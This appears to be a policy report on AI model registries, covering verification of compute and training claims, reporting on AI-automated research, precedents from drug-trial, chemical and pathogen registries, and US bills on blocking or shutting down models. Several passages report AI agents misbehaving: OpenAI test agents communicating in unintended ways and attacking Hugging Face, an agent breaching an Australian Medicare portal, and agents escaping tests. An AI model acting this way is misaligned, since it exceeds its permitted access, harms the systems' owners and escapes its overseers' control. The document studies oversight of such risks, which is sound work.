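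Companies sometimes describe their internal work voluntarily. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that two leading laboratories separately disclosed in September 2026 that AI was increasingly building the next version of itself. Officials can use such disclosures, but the companies choose what to disclose, when, and how to measure it, so the accounts are hard to compare or to follow over time.

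| Question | Public sources | What a registry would add |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is the largest run growing? | Good estimates for known models | Planned runs and unreleased models |
| Who trains frontier models? | Companies that have released or announced one | Companies that have done neither |
| How soon do open models catch up? | Delay since the closed model's release | Delay since the closed model's training |
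| What have developers tested? | System cards for released models | The same questions for every model |
| How do people use models, and who gets hurt? | Scattered reports | Little, without separate usage and incident reports |

The main new information a registry would give a government is advance notice of training runs and a list of the models that companies use before release. The list would be less new than in 2023, because California now collects regular summaries of the risks from large developers' internal use of their models, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. But these summaries need not list every model or its compute, and none of the three states asks about planned runs.

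### Unreleased models and the incidents of 2026

Unreleased models became a practical problem for governments in the summer of 2026. Fortune notes that earlier governance proposals often overlooked what companies do with models internally, but an unreleased model was partly behind the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. Rocco also mentions incidents at Anthropic and Meta in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*.

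A record of training runs would not have stopped the July attack. The agents communicated in a way their testers had not intended, so OpenAI could not have reported it beforehand. At most, officials would have learned from an entry that the company had a powerful new research model, if its training run was above the threshold. Under the rule that federal officials proposed in 2024, they could then have asked for the model's results on software vulnerabilities and self-replication, and about the company's safety measures more generally. A good question about how OpenAI kept test agents off the internet might have led someone to check, which is a real benefit, but it depends on an official thinking to ask in time.

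According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The registry would have been more useful the day after the attack. Officials would have wanted to warn other companies testing models of similar ability about the same weakness. With a list of unreleased models, they could have identified and warned those companies in an afternoon. Instead, they had to rely on contacts, published announcements and whatever the companies volunteered.

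*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. Australia needed to be told promptly that someone had entered its system. A duty to notify victims within a few days would have achieved this, but even a complete American registry of training runs would not have. California requires reports within 15 days, but only for a narrow class of incidents, and the reports go to a Californian agency rather than to the victims.

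In a letter to the Senate that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They said neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what these models could do. A registry with independent testing addresses this lack of insight, but concealed accidents call for incident reports.

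Incident reports and the registry are also more informative together, because the registry gives the number of models that could have had an incident. Suppose that in one quarter officials receive three reports of agents escaping from tests. If companies were testing six unreleased models, something is badly wrong with how they contain them. If they were testing 300, the problem is much rarer, though still serious. A rising count of incidents might turn out to mean only that companies were testing more models or reporting more honestly.

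The June 2026 federal framework could also reduce the blind spot. Fortune reads it as suggesting that a company may have to limit its own staff's use of a frontier model while the government evaluates that model. The limit would apply only to models that companies submit, so officials would still benefit from knowing which models companies had withheld.

### Checking what developers report

All these uses assume that developers report accurately. Reuel and colleagues propose registries as one way to track models that change after release, but say it isn't clear what such a registry should store or how anyone could verify that information. An inspector has to check both that a reported run happened as described and that the company didn't conduct another one in secret. The second check is harder because it requires accounting for computers that might have been used for an unreported run.

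Records of chips allow a rough version of it. Suppose Birch owns 100,000 processors that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and reports a single run of 2 × 10^26 operations in a 90-day quarter. At 40% of peak speed, the cluster could have performed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

That leaves about 1.1 × 10^26 unexplained, enough for another run above the threshold. Birch might reply that it used the remaining time to answer customers' questions, or that its training software was inefficient. At about 26% of peak speed, the reported run would have taken the whole quarter. The calculation gives an inspector a reason to ask for the cluster's activity records, though it can't prove that Birch hid anything. Inspectors could also use it to catch large lies, because a company that reported a tenth of its true compute would have to explain a great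 deal of idle hardware.

To make the calculation, officials need to know who has the chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Our Priorities* calls for large data centres to report to the government and for American cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks do. The group proposes the customer checks to stop foreign developers getting round export controls, but the same records would let officials compare what a developer reports with what it rented. Biden's order had a more limited requirement, which Narayanan and colleagues describe: cloud companies had to inform the government when a foreign customer tried to buy enough computing power to train a large model. They would not have had to report an American developer renting the same machines.

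Chips can also disappear from the records. Reuel and colleagues wrote that advanced chips under American export controls were easy to smuggle, and that nobody could determine a chip's location or owner once it had left the country. One idea is to time how long the chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Inspectors could also visit the data centre and count the chips.

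More ambitious methods would check the run itself. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that a company show it had conducted no forbidden run, partly by proving which runs it had conducted. The company would save snapshots of the model during training, along with a description of the run, and give inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each snapshot that would reveal any later change. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the training and check whether they got the same model. Reuel and colleagues note that training involves some randomness, so an honest repeat may not match exactly. They add that both sides have to trust the computers used for the repeat, and that nobody has made the method efficient enough for the largest models.

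Alternatively, a secure area inside the chip could sign a statement of which program it had run, without disclosing the program's secrets. Nvidia built such an area into its H100 chip. But when Reuel and colleagues reviewed the technology, most versions didn't work across the many chips that companies use together to train a large model, and outsiders had barely tested their security. The researchers also warned that governments could use similar technology to monitor or control far more computing than necessary. One safeguard is to design the system to send information only when the owner agrees.

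Claims about training data are harder to check than claims about compute. Reuel and colleagues describe a method for proving that a model came from a particular dataset, but it can miss a small amount of harmful material that a developer has added. It also doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training. A developer that hid a collection of dangerous virus research from the registry might well go undetected.

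Even accurate test results can go out of date. An inspector has to know that the model a company tested is the one it now uses. In principle, a secure computer could issue a certificate for the tested version, and customers' software could check that the model in use still matched it. Reuel and colleagues point out that companies may change their systems more often than auditors can examine them, so the certificate would keep expiring.

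For now, officials could check compute figures roughly and would need people to check the rest. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law published in August 2026, would have government examiners test each covered developer's models and inspect its safety practices. Its example is the Federal Reserve, which keeps standing teams to supervise the largest American banks. Examiners may find through testing that a model has passed a danger level without the company responding, or through inspection that the company never ran the tests it described. The blueprint would also protect whistleblowers, who are perhaps the most likely to reveal a training run that appears nowhere in the paperwork.

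### Comparing the tests and reading the filings

In the invented registry, Alder and Birch both answered "yes" to testing for biological misuse. Alder might have paid experts to test its model for 500 hours with the safeguards switched off, while Birch might have spent a weekend asking its model a list of questions. Counting both answers toward the 60% treats the two tests as equal.

Officials could learn much more from a few extra questions about each test: who ran it, how long it took, whether the testers had removed the safeguards, and what result would have worried them. The blueprint would require some of this information. Every developer would have to explain how it tests for five kinds of risk, why its methods are good enough, and which results would make it respond. The five risks are weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattack, automated AI research, harmful manipulation,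 and autonomy, which includes loss of control. The companies' answers would then fall under the same headings, but their scores would still come from different tests. To get comparable scores, government examiners would have to give all the models the same test, at least for a few abilities.

The government would also need staff who can interpret the filings. In October 2023, Narayanan and colleagues doubted that agencies had the money and expertise to carry out Biden's order. They pointed to a 2020 order that had asked federal agencies only to publish lists of how they used AI. Three years later, compliance was uneven and inadequate. Agencies that struggle to list their own uses of AI may not be able to interpret a company's account of an experimental model.

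Money would help, and the Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* asks Congress to give the Commerce Department's testing centre at least $84 million a year. That is not much more than the $70 million Heim and Koessler estimated for the computing in a single run of 10^26 operations. Under the blueprint, the volume of work would eventually require outside help, and accredited private firms could join the examinations once enough good ones existed. The government would always do some of the examinations itself so that its staff kept their skills. Few such firms exist yet, so a registry created soon would need a public staff first.

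A small office can still learn from a large registry if the entries have a standard form. Software can calculate growth rates and flag missing tests, as in the six-run example, so the staff can focus on the exceptions. The office could see without experts that Cedar had done no testing, but it would need them to judge whether Alder's 500 hours of testing were any good.

### Reporting how AI builds new models

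A list of runs may become a poorer guide to the future if AI systems do more of the research. Compute figures measure how much hardware a company uses, but not how quickly its AI agents are finding better ways to use it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to report on this directly. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the idea in October as a way to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. At the time, Jay Clayton's task force was working out the government's relationship with developers.

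The August blueprint would cover companies that have begun training a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file a confidential report each quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a major change. The timetable imitates the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges, which file quarterly accounts and report important events as they happen.

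Each quarterly report would give the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each of four categories of research. Companies could add estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement, because inspectors can check computer records more easily than estimates of saved labour. Companies would also report how much of the AI's work their staff had examined, and whether they had the time, information and power to stop a bad result before others built on it.

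The amount of work matters as well as the share that people check. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 pieces of research in one quarter and staff examine 10% of them, or 1,000. In the next quarter the agents produce 50,000 and staff examine 4%, or 2,000. Staff have examined twice as many pieces, but the number left unexamined has risen from 9,000 to 48,000. If several companies reported figures like these in the same year, the government would learn that unexamined research was growing across the industry, which it could not learn from a list of finished models.

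The reports might also help settle whether AI that improves AI will cause runaway progress, as some researchers expect, or whether the gains will stall, as others do. The blueprint argues that the evidence is now held by companies that have reasons to keep it private. Comparing a few years of quarterly figures with the compute and test scores of the resulting models would show whether faster improvement had followed more automation. It would be difficult to prove that automation was the cause, because there are only a handful of companies and hardware and data are improving at the same time.

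It is hard to define what companies should report. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, a sceptical review of proposals to restrict AI that improves itself, asks whether using a coding agent to improve the training software should count, and what happens if the agent also runs the experiments and picks the best result. Lorica raises these questions as an objection to a ban, under which a company has to know exactly what is forbidden. A vague definition is less of a problem for a reporting rule, because it wouldn't force any company to stop work. But if Alder counts every use of a coding agent and Birch counts only experiments that ran without a human, their figures aren't comparable. The blueprint would leave the measurement rules to regulators, who could revise them as research methods changed.

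The blueprint would keep most of this from the public. Companies would publish summaries only for the category covering safety, evaluation and oversight, and the government would publish a combined report each year. Even that would improve on the 2024 federal survey, from which officials published no totals. With so few companies, though, a combined figure could reveal an individual company's data. If only two developers reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn its rival's. Officials could avoid this by publishing ranges or rates of change.

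International agreements would depend more on such figures. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. The institute recommends that American officials use their talks with China to prepare ways of verifying what each side does. A domestic registry would let them practise verification first on companies whose data centres they can enter. It would also give them a baseline for how fast American companies are moving, which the government needs before it can credibly promise to slow them down.

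## Have registries in other fields improved knowledge of risk?

Governments have kept registries of drug trials, industrial chemicals and dangerous pathogens for many years, and McKernon and colleagues cite all three as precedents for an AI registry. These precedents show that registration is a normal requirement for a risky industry, but not that it improves knowledge of the risks. Researchers have gathered a fair amount of evidence on that question for drugs and chemicals, and it is mixed. The registries revealed things that nobody could have learned from a single filing, but many of the filings were late, incomplete or wrong.

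### How registering a trial exposes what is missing

A clinical trial compares patients given a treatment with patients given a placebo or a different treatment. Researchers who disliked a result could once leave it unpublished, so doctors who relied on medical journals saw too many successes. The US government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Researchers enter a trial's purpose, design, who can take part, and the primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment. Anyone can look for trials that should have finished but have no results, or compare the primary outcome in the registry with the one in the published article.

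Changing the primary outcome matters because of chance. Under the usual statistical test, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure. If a trial records 20 unrelated measures, the chance that the drug appears to help on at least one is:

1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 40%

Researchers who can choose a drug trial's main outcome measure after seeing the results have a good chance of publishing a finding that an ineffective drug works. If they have to name the measure beforehand, readers can notice if they change it.

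Clinical trial registries have let readers catch many changes to trials' primary outcomes. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* examined 389 trials that had registered a clear primary outcome in advance, and found that 130 (33%) had changed at least one primary outcome by publication. In 66 of the 130, the researchers dropped the registered outcome or stopped calling it primary. In another 40, they published a new primary outcome. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a review of earlier checks, found that a median of 31% of trials had discrepancies in their primary outcomes.

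Because the registry is public, people with no official role can check published trials against it. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked trials as leading journals published them and wrote to the journals about misreported outcomes in 58 of them. Across the 67 trials they checked, 354 registered outcomes were missing from the articles and 357 new ones had been added without explanation, according to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*. Registration did not stop researchers from switching outcomes, even in leading journals, but it allowed outsiders to detect the switching.

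A registry can reveal changes to a trial only if the entry is early and specific. The researchers who found the 130 changed trials started with 559 articles but had to exclude 170 (30%), because four trials were never registered, 92 were registered only after they finished, and 74 were registered with no primary outcome or an unclear one.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined whether registering trials affects their reported results. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, while all of the later ones had.

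| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Benefit on the primary outcome | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| Article names a primary outcome | 23 | 25 |
| Comparison with a placebo | 18 | 16 |

The share of trials that found a benefit fell from 57% to 8%, though the treatments had not necessarily got worse. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary one, so nearly half might have reported a success if they had been free to choose the measure.

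Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. Trials compared drugs with a placebo about as often in both periods, so the later drugs did not face tougher comparisons with other treatments. Company funding would tend to produce more positive results, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some.

But much else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish a cause. In their list of trials, 18 of the 25 later ones received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so most of those probably joined the registry partway through. Registering late can still commit researchers to a primary outcome before anyone sees the results, but it can't have influenced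 the trial's design.

However, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* compared registered and unregistered trials of new cancer drugs and found that the registered ones were just as likely to favour the drug, even after allowing for trial size and sponsorship. This may be because companies registered trials early when they expected them to go well.

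The heart trials are therefore striking but weak evidence that registration removes false successes. The evidence that registration reveals when trials change the outcomes they report is much stronger, because those studies compare each trial with its own registry entry and don't depend on what else was happening in medicine.

### How many sponsors report their results

A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many US trials to post results in the registry within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome, but detailed rules took effect only in January 2017. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every registered trial whose results were due by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, 1,722 (41%) had reported on time and 2,686 (64%) had reported at all. Companies reported on time more often than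 universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few. The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31%.

Results missing from a trial registry may still be available elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results in the registry, but 81% had results available somewhere within five years, often in a journal. Many of the gaps that DeVito and colleagues counted may be due to neglected paperwork rather than secrecy.

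Reporting seems to have improved since. Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* cites a public tracker that put compliance at 77.7% of 19,429 trials in October 2023, though that count may include late results. In April 2026, just after sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, the FDA, the American drug regulator, announced that 29.6% of the studies very likely to be covered had posted no results (FDA 2026). The FDA and the tracker selected studies differently, so the two figures don't show whether reporting improved or worsened between 2023 and 2026.

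The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, so a sponsor could owe over $3.65 million for a trial that was a year late. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list shows eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines. Notices alone may be enough when the agency sends them. Four of the first five sponsors to get one had dealt with the problem by July 2023, according to Public Citizen. Califf, Cutler and colleagues, most of them FDA officials, call the approach very effective in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025). But five sponsors is a very small sample, and thousands of other late sponsors never received a notice.

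Califf and colleagues also estimate that the duty to report results covers less than 15% of the registered studies that began between 2017 and 2023. The law doesn't require results from the rest, which include early safety trials and studies that only observe patients.

### Did pollution fall, or only reported pollution?

The US Toxics Release Inventory is probably the closest thing to a public record of an entire area of risk. A 1986 law requires factories and other sites to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and soil, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. EPA's *2006 TRI Public Data Release* covers 22,880 sites and 4.25 billion pounds of chemicals in one year.

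In the US Toxics Release Inventory, companies reported large falls in their air emissions. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared those reports with readings from EPA pollution monitors and found that the readings did not always show matching declines, so some of the reported reductions may not have happened. But monitors also pick up pollution from sources outside the inventory, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone misreported.

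De Marchi and Hamilton therefore ran a second test, which needs only the numbers themselves. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, low first digits are the most common, a pattern called Benford's law:

share of figures that begin with digit d = log10(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the figures should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who guess or invent numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. Where the monitor readings followed the declining pattern, accurate company reports should have followed it too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that plants gave poor estimates for two heavily regulated chemicals. The test can't show which plants did this or whether it was deliberate.

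The EPA also looks for errors. Its *TRI Data Quality* describes searches for sites that report the same quantities for more than two years, or that gave different figures to another EPA programme. It has also surveyed sites in person from time to time, but its *TRI Data Quality Reports* describes those surveys as voluntary and confidential, so a company with something to hide could presumably decline.

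Even with these faults, the inventory helped researchers link toxic releases to infant health, which no single filing could do. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) matched it with American birth and death records. The paper found that exposure before birth was associated with shorter pregnancies and lower birth weights, and that several of the chemicals raised the probability that a baby would die. Pounds released are a crude measure of danger, as FLOP are, because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. The figures became useful because researchers could compare them with good health records kept by others.

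Such a registry can also become less detailed. In December 2006, the EPA allowed more sites to file a short certificate instead of the full form, to reduce the burden on companies. *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, warned that people living nearby could have less information.

### Missing safety data in Europe

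The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies that make or import more than a tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency. They must submit data on its toxicity and safe use as well as the quantity, and the requirements grow with the tonnage.

Scientists at BfR, Germany's risk assessment institute, checked whether companies had supplied the data in 1,814 dossiers for substances with a volume of at least 1,000 tonnes a year (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015, *REACH Compliance*). They looked at eight subjects, including genetic damage, harm to reproduction and how the substance breaks down in the environment. They judged that 58% of the dossiers fell short on at least one subject, could not reach a verdict on another 42%, and found that one dossier passed on all eight.

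Finding only one complete dossier out of 1,814 is less bad than it sounds, because a dossier had to pass on all eight subjects. According to BfR, about a third of dossiers passed on an average subject, a third lacked important data and a third were inconclusive. If a dossier had an independent one-in-three chance of passing on each subject, its chance of passing on all eight would be (1/3)^8, or 1 in 6,561, so the result is not surprising. Many of the inconclusive cases were also legitimate in principle. Companies had used results from a similar substance or argued that they could skip a test, which REACH encourages to spare animals.

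The clear failures are harder to excuse because, as Springer and colleagues found, companies had often tested a material that did not match the substance they were registering, or had run a study that did not follow the official guidelines. BfR checked a further 2,053 dossiers for volumes between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and their average pass rate was higher, at 45%.

The regulation requires the European agency to check only 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band, so a company with a weak dossier had little reason to expect a check. Many dossiers also went out of date. The Food Packaging Forum cites a 2019 finding that 55% of companies had no system for updating their dossiers and 18% were breaking the rule requiring updates. The agency's latest review still lists data quality and late updates among its problems, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation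 under REACH and CLP* (2026).

### Pathogens and the use of inspection

The US Federal Select Agent Program keeps a national database of organisations that handle listed dangerous substances, including the microbes and toxins that most worry biosecurity officials. According to McKernon and colleagues, each organisation must disclose its line of work, a responsible contact, which listed substances it will handle, who has access to them, and how it keeps them safe and secure. Inspectors confirm the information, and officials run background checks on key people.

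Inspectors check this record, unlike the ones for chemicals. If a laboratory writes that only six people enter a certain room, an inspector can ask to see the door log. Errors can therefore be found without waiting years for a researcher to notice odd figures. Officials get a reliable account of who holds what and how they guard it. This helps them prevent theft and trace the source of an outbreak, but it does not tell them how likely an accident is.

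An AI registry could adopt this approach most easily for model weights. Officials could check who can access the files, on which machines, and whether the security matches the developer's description. Counting copies would not help much, since a thief can copy the files and leave the originals in place. Pathogens pose a somewhat similar problem: someone can grow a large stock from a tiny sample, so checks on people and security matter more than an exact inventory.

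### Which of these features the AI proposals have

The main benefit of trial registration is that researchers commit to a plan before they know the results. The registry McKernon and colleagues designed would lose most of that benefit, because a developer would file after testing its model and could leave out tests with embarrassing results. The federal rule proposed in 2024 would have required earlier reporting, but it also would not have made developers name their tests in advance.

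A registry of training runs could easily ask developers to file their testing plans in advance. For example, a developer could commit to testing whether the model helps with biological weapons when its safeguards are switched off, and give the score at which it would delay release. If the developer never reported the result, officials would know what to ask for. California's public safety frameworks already do some of this. Outsiders could compare a company's framework with its later transparency reports, as Goldacre and colleagues did with the plans and reports of clinical trials. But a framework that promises only "appropriate" testing would be as hard to check as the 74 trials with no clear primary outcome.

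Most of the AI proposals would keep detailed entries confidential. In medicine and chemicals, outsiders found many of the worst problems because the data were public. An office that kept its entries confidential would have to do all that checking with its own staff. Companies have good reasons to want some secrecy, but even a little makes outside checking harder. ClinicalTrials.gov withholds whether a trial is part of an application to sell a new drug, so DeVito and colleagues had to exclude every trial for which that fact decided whether the law applied. Publishing a developer's list of planned tests and a note of which results had arrived would reveal few secrets.

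The proposals would only partly produce comparable measures. Training compute has a standard unit, just as lead is measured in pounds, but safety tests have no equivalent of the REACH guidelines, which let German scientists mark a study as inadequate without debating what counts as adequate.

Independent checks have gained more ground than any other feature since 2024. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and the August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would send in government examiners. McKernon and colleagues rely more on penalties, proposing to fine developers a percentage of annual turnover and to require customers to use only registered models. The customer requirement may be the stronger penalty, because a developer loses money as soon as a customer refuses to buy. A fine depends on an agency being willing to impose it, and the FDA's record is not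 encouraging.

### Why the comparison may fail

Much of what researchers learned from older registries depended on large numbers of entries, which a registry of frontier AI training runs would lack. ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and the Toxics Release Inventory covered nearly 23,000 sites. Federal officials thought that at most 15 companies would have to report under the 2024 AI rule. Fifteen filings are too few for a test of their first digits against Benford's law. A before-and-after comparison would be useless with a handful of models, since it was unreliable even with 55 heart trials.

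A registry is easier to enforce when it covers few companies. The European agency could say in its defence that it had thousands of dossiers to read. An office with 15 companies on its list could read every filing in full, visit each company once a year and notice at once if one failed to report. If an AI registry works, it will probably resemble the pathogen programme more than the chemical inventory.

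A more serious difference is that developers change their AI models almost weekly. REACH dossiers went out of date even though the chemicals they describe stay the same. If an AI registry copied the one-year deadline for trial results, many of the results would describe models that people had already stopped using. Shorter deadlines would help, but small university sponsors were among the worst at meeting the one-year deadline, and small AI developers may struggle too.

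The hardest problem is that nobody has agreed on a measure of harm from AI. Kaplan and Irvin could recalculate the relative risk for all their trials because researchers had counted heart attacks, deaths or some other defined result. Currie and Schmieder had birth weights. An official with a complete list of training runs would have no similar measure of outcomes to compare it with.

Medical device regulation offers a possible model for tracking harms short of a catastrophe. The FDA keeps a list of devices, a database of identifiers that distinguish one version of a device from another, and a separate system for reports of injuries and malfunctions. Someone who suspects that a version is faulty can look for it in the injury reports. If an AI registry gave each model version a number, and hospitals, banks and police included that number when they reported an incident, officials could begin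 to see which kinds of model were involved in harm. Those reporting an incident that involved an open-weight model would often have no number to include, because an attacker running a modified copy is unlikely to leave one behind.

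## Should a registry lead to licensing?

The FDA decides which new drugs companies may sell in the United States, but no American agency has a similar standing power over AI models. Some supporters of a registry want it to make licensing easier to introduce later. Narayanan and colleagues, who were sceptical of licensing, noted in October 2023 that a registry might become a "stepping stone" to it.

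### The case for registering first

A regulator can't license developers it doesn't know about, and a registry would identify them. It would also give an agency some staff with experience studying real models, and a few years of records to help Congress decide whether licensing was worthwhile. Hadfield and colleagues called registration an important foundation for licensing if the public later wanted it for some uses, such as models that manage the power grid. They noted that lawyers, insurers, hospitals and stockbrokers already need licences, but left open whether AI developers would, since disclosure and auditing might be enough.

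The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and officials can find all of them without a registry. A registry will be more useful for identifying companies once dozens of them can train such models. A better reason to set up a registry before licensing is that its records could provide evidence for or against licensing. For example, if most serious incidents involved models that companies were still testing, requiring a licence to release models would not have prevented them.

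Other proposals from 2023 would have moved faster. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to make developers comply, with licensing as one option. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that combined licences, liability and registration, as Narayanan and colleagues noted. An independent body would license the developers of advanced general-purpose models, who would have to register information about their models as a condition of the licence. Officials would have had to write the licence conditions before they had any records to learn from.

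### From a record to a permit

Suppose that Cedar, the invented open-weight developer from the six-run example, wants to release a new model. A legislature could turn a plain record into a permit by adding to it one rule at a time:

1. Cedar must file an entry or pay a fine. It can still release an unregistered model if it is willing to pay.
2. Nobody may use an unregistered model. Customers now ask Cedar for proof of registration, so it has to file, but it doesn't have to do anything else.
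3. Officials may refuse or remove an entry. Because of the ban on use, Cedar loses its market if they do. If they can act only on missing or false information, Cedar can fix the problem by telling the truth.
4. Cedar's model must also meet a safety condition, such as passing a test for biological misuse. Cedar can now file a perfect entry and still have to keep the model off the market.
5. Cedar must wait for a set period before release, so that officials have time to decide.

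The safety condition makes the biggest difference. A proposal gives officials a licensing power, whatever the law calls it, if they could stop a developer that had filed everything truthfully and on time.

The waiting period matters especially for open-weight models. Without one, Cedar could file and publish the weights on the same day, and removing the entry a week later would not affect the copies people had already downloaded. The law also has to settle what happens when officials miss their deadline. An understaffed office will let models through unexamined if a missed deadline counts as approval, and will hold up harmless models for months if it counts as refusal.

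The 2023 proposal by Hadfield and colleagues includes the ban on use and the power to remove an entry, but no safety condition or waiting period. Officials could remove a developer for "inadequate or deceptive disclosures", so an honest developer would normally be safe. But an official who disliked a model could keep calling the description of its capabilities "inadequate" until the developer ran more tests. The registry would then work much like a licence. A law could prevent this by listing exactly what a complete entry contains and giving developers a right of appeal.

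McKernon and colleagues specified the contents of an entry and ruled out both licensing and compulsory safety standards, so their denial that the registry was a "foot in the door" is a fair description of the design. But once developers have to register before deployment and customers have to check the register, a legislature could turn registration into a licence by adding a single safety condition. That would be much easier than building a licensing system from nothing.

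### Bills to block models or shut them down

In December 2024, five U.S. senators led by Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have let officials block new AI models. A new office in the Commerce Department would have overseen models trained with more than 10^26 operations and available to users in the United States. Before deploying such a model, the developer would have had to run a test designed by the office and submit the results. The office could then have opened a review lasting up to 90 days. If it found that the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, it could have prohibited deployment.

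A developer that lost could have asked for a second review, which would have taken up to another 90 days, and could have appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have had 90 days to decide. Allowing five days for the notice after each review, a developer that used both routes in turn might have waited:

90 + 5 + 90 + 5 + 90 = 280 days

Anson Ho estimated for Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a competitor could have matched the model by then with about a sixth of the compute.

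The bill defined deployment as giving people access outside the developer's custody, so it would not have covered a model like the unreleased one involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when that Congress ended, about two weeks after the senators introduced it.

Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with a bill that starts with testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up standardised tests, some of them classified, for models above 10^26 operations. It would look for dangers including signs of scheming, loss of control and usefulness to foreign adversaries, and use the results to develop options for managing the risks. Developers would have to take part before deploying a model. Officials could block deployment if a company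 refused testing, but would need further legislation to block it if the model did badly. The bill is probably the clearest legislative example of the stepping-stone idea, with a testing programme in place of a registry.

Solender reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that the sponsors pressed for a vote in September 2026, citing that summer's hacks by AI agents. House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before the election, and Trump dismissed the idea that AI endangered humanity.

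Meanwhile, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger measure. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

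In July, days after news of the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, one of two House proposals that focus on emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in situations like a loss of control. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing to train, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Developers could still release models without asking permission, so the bill wouldn't create a licence.

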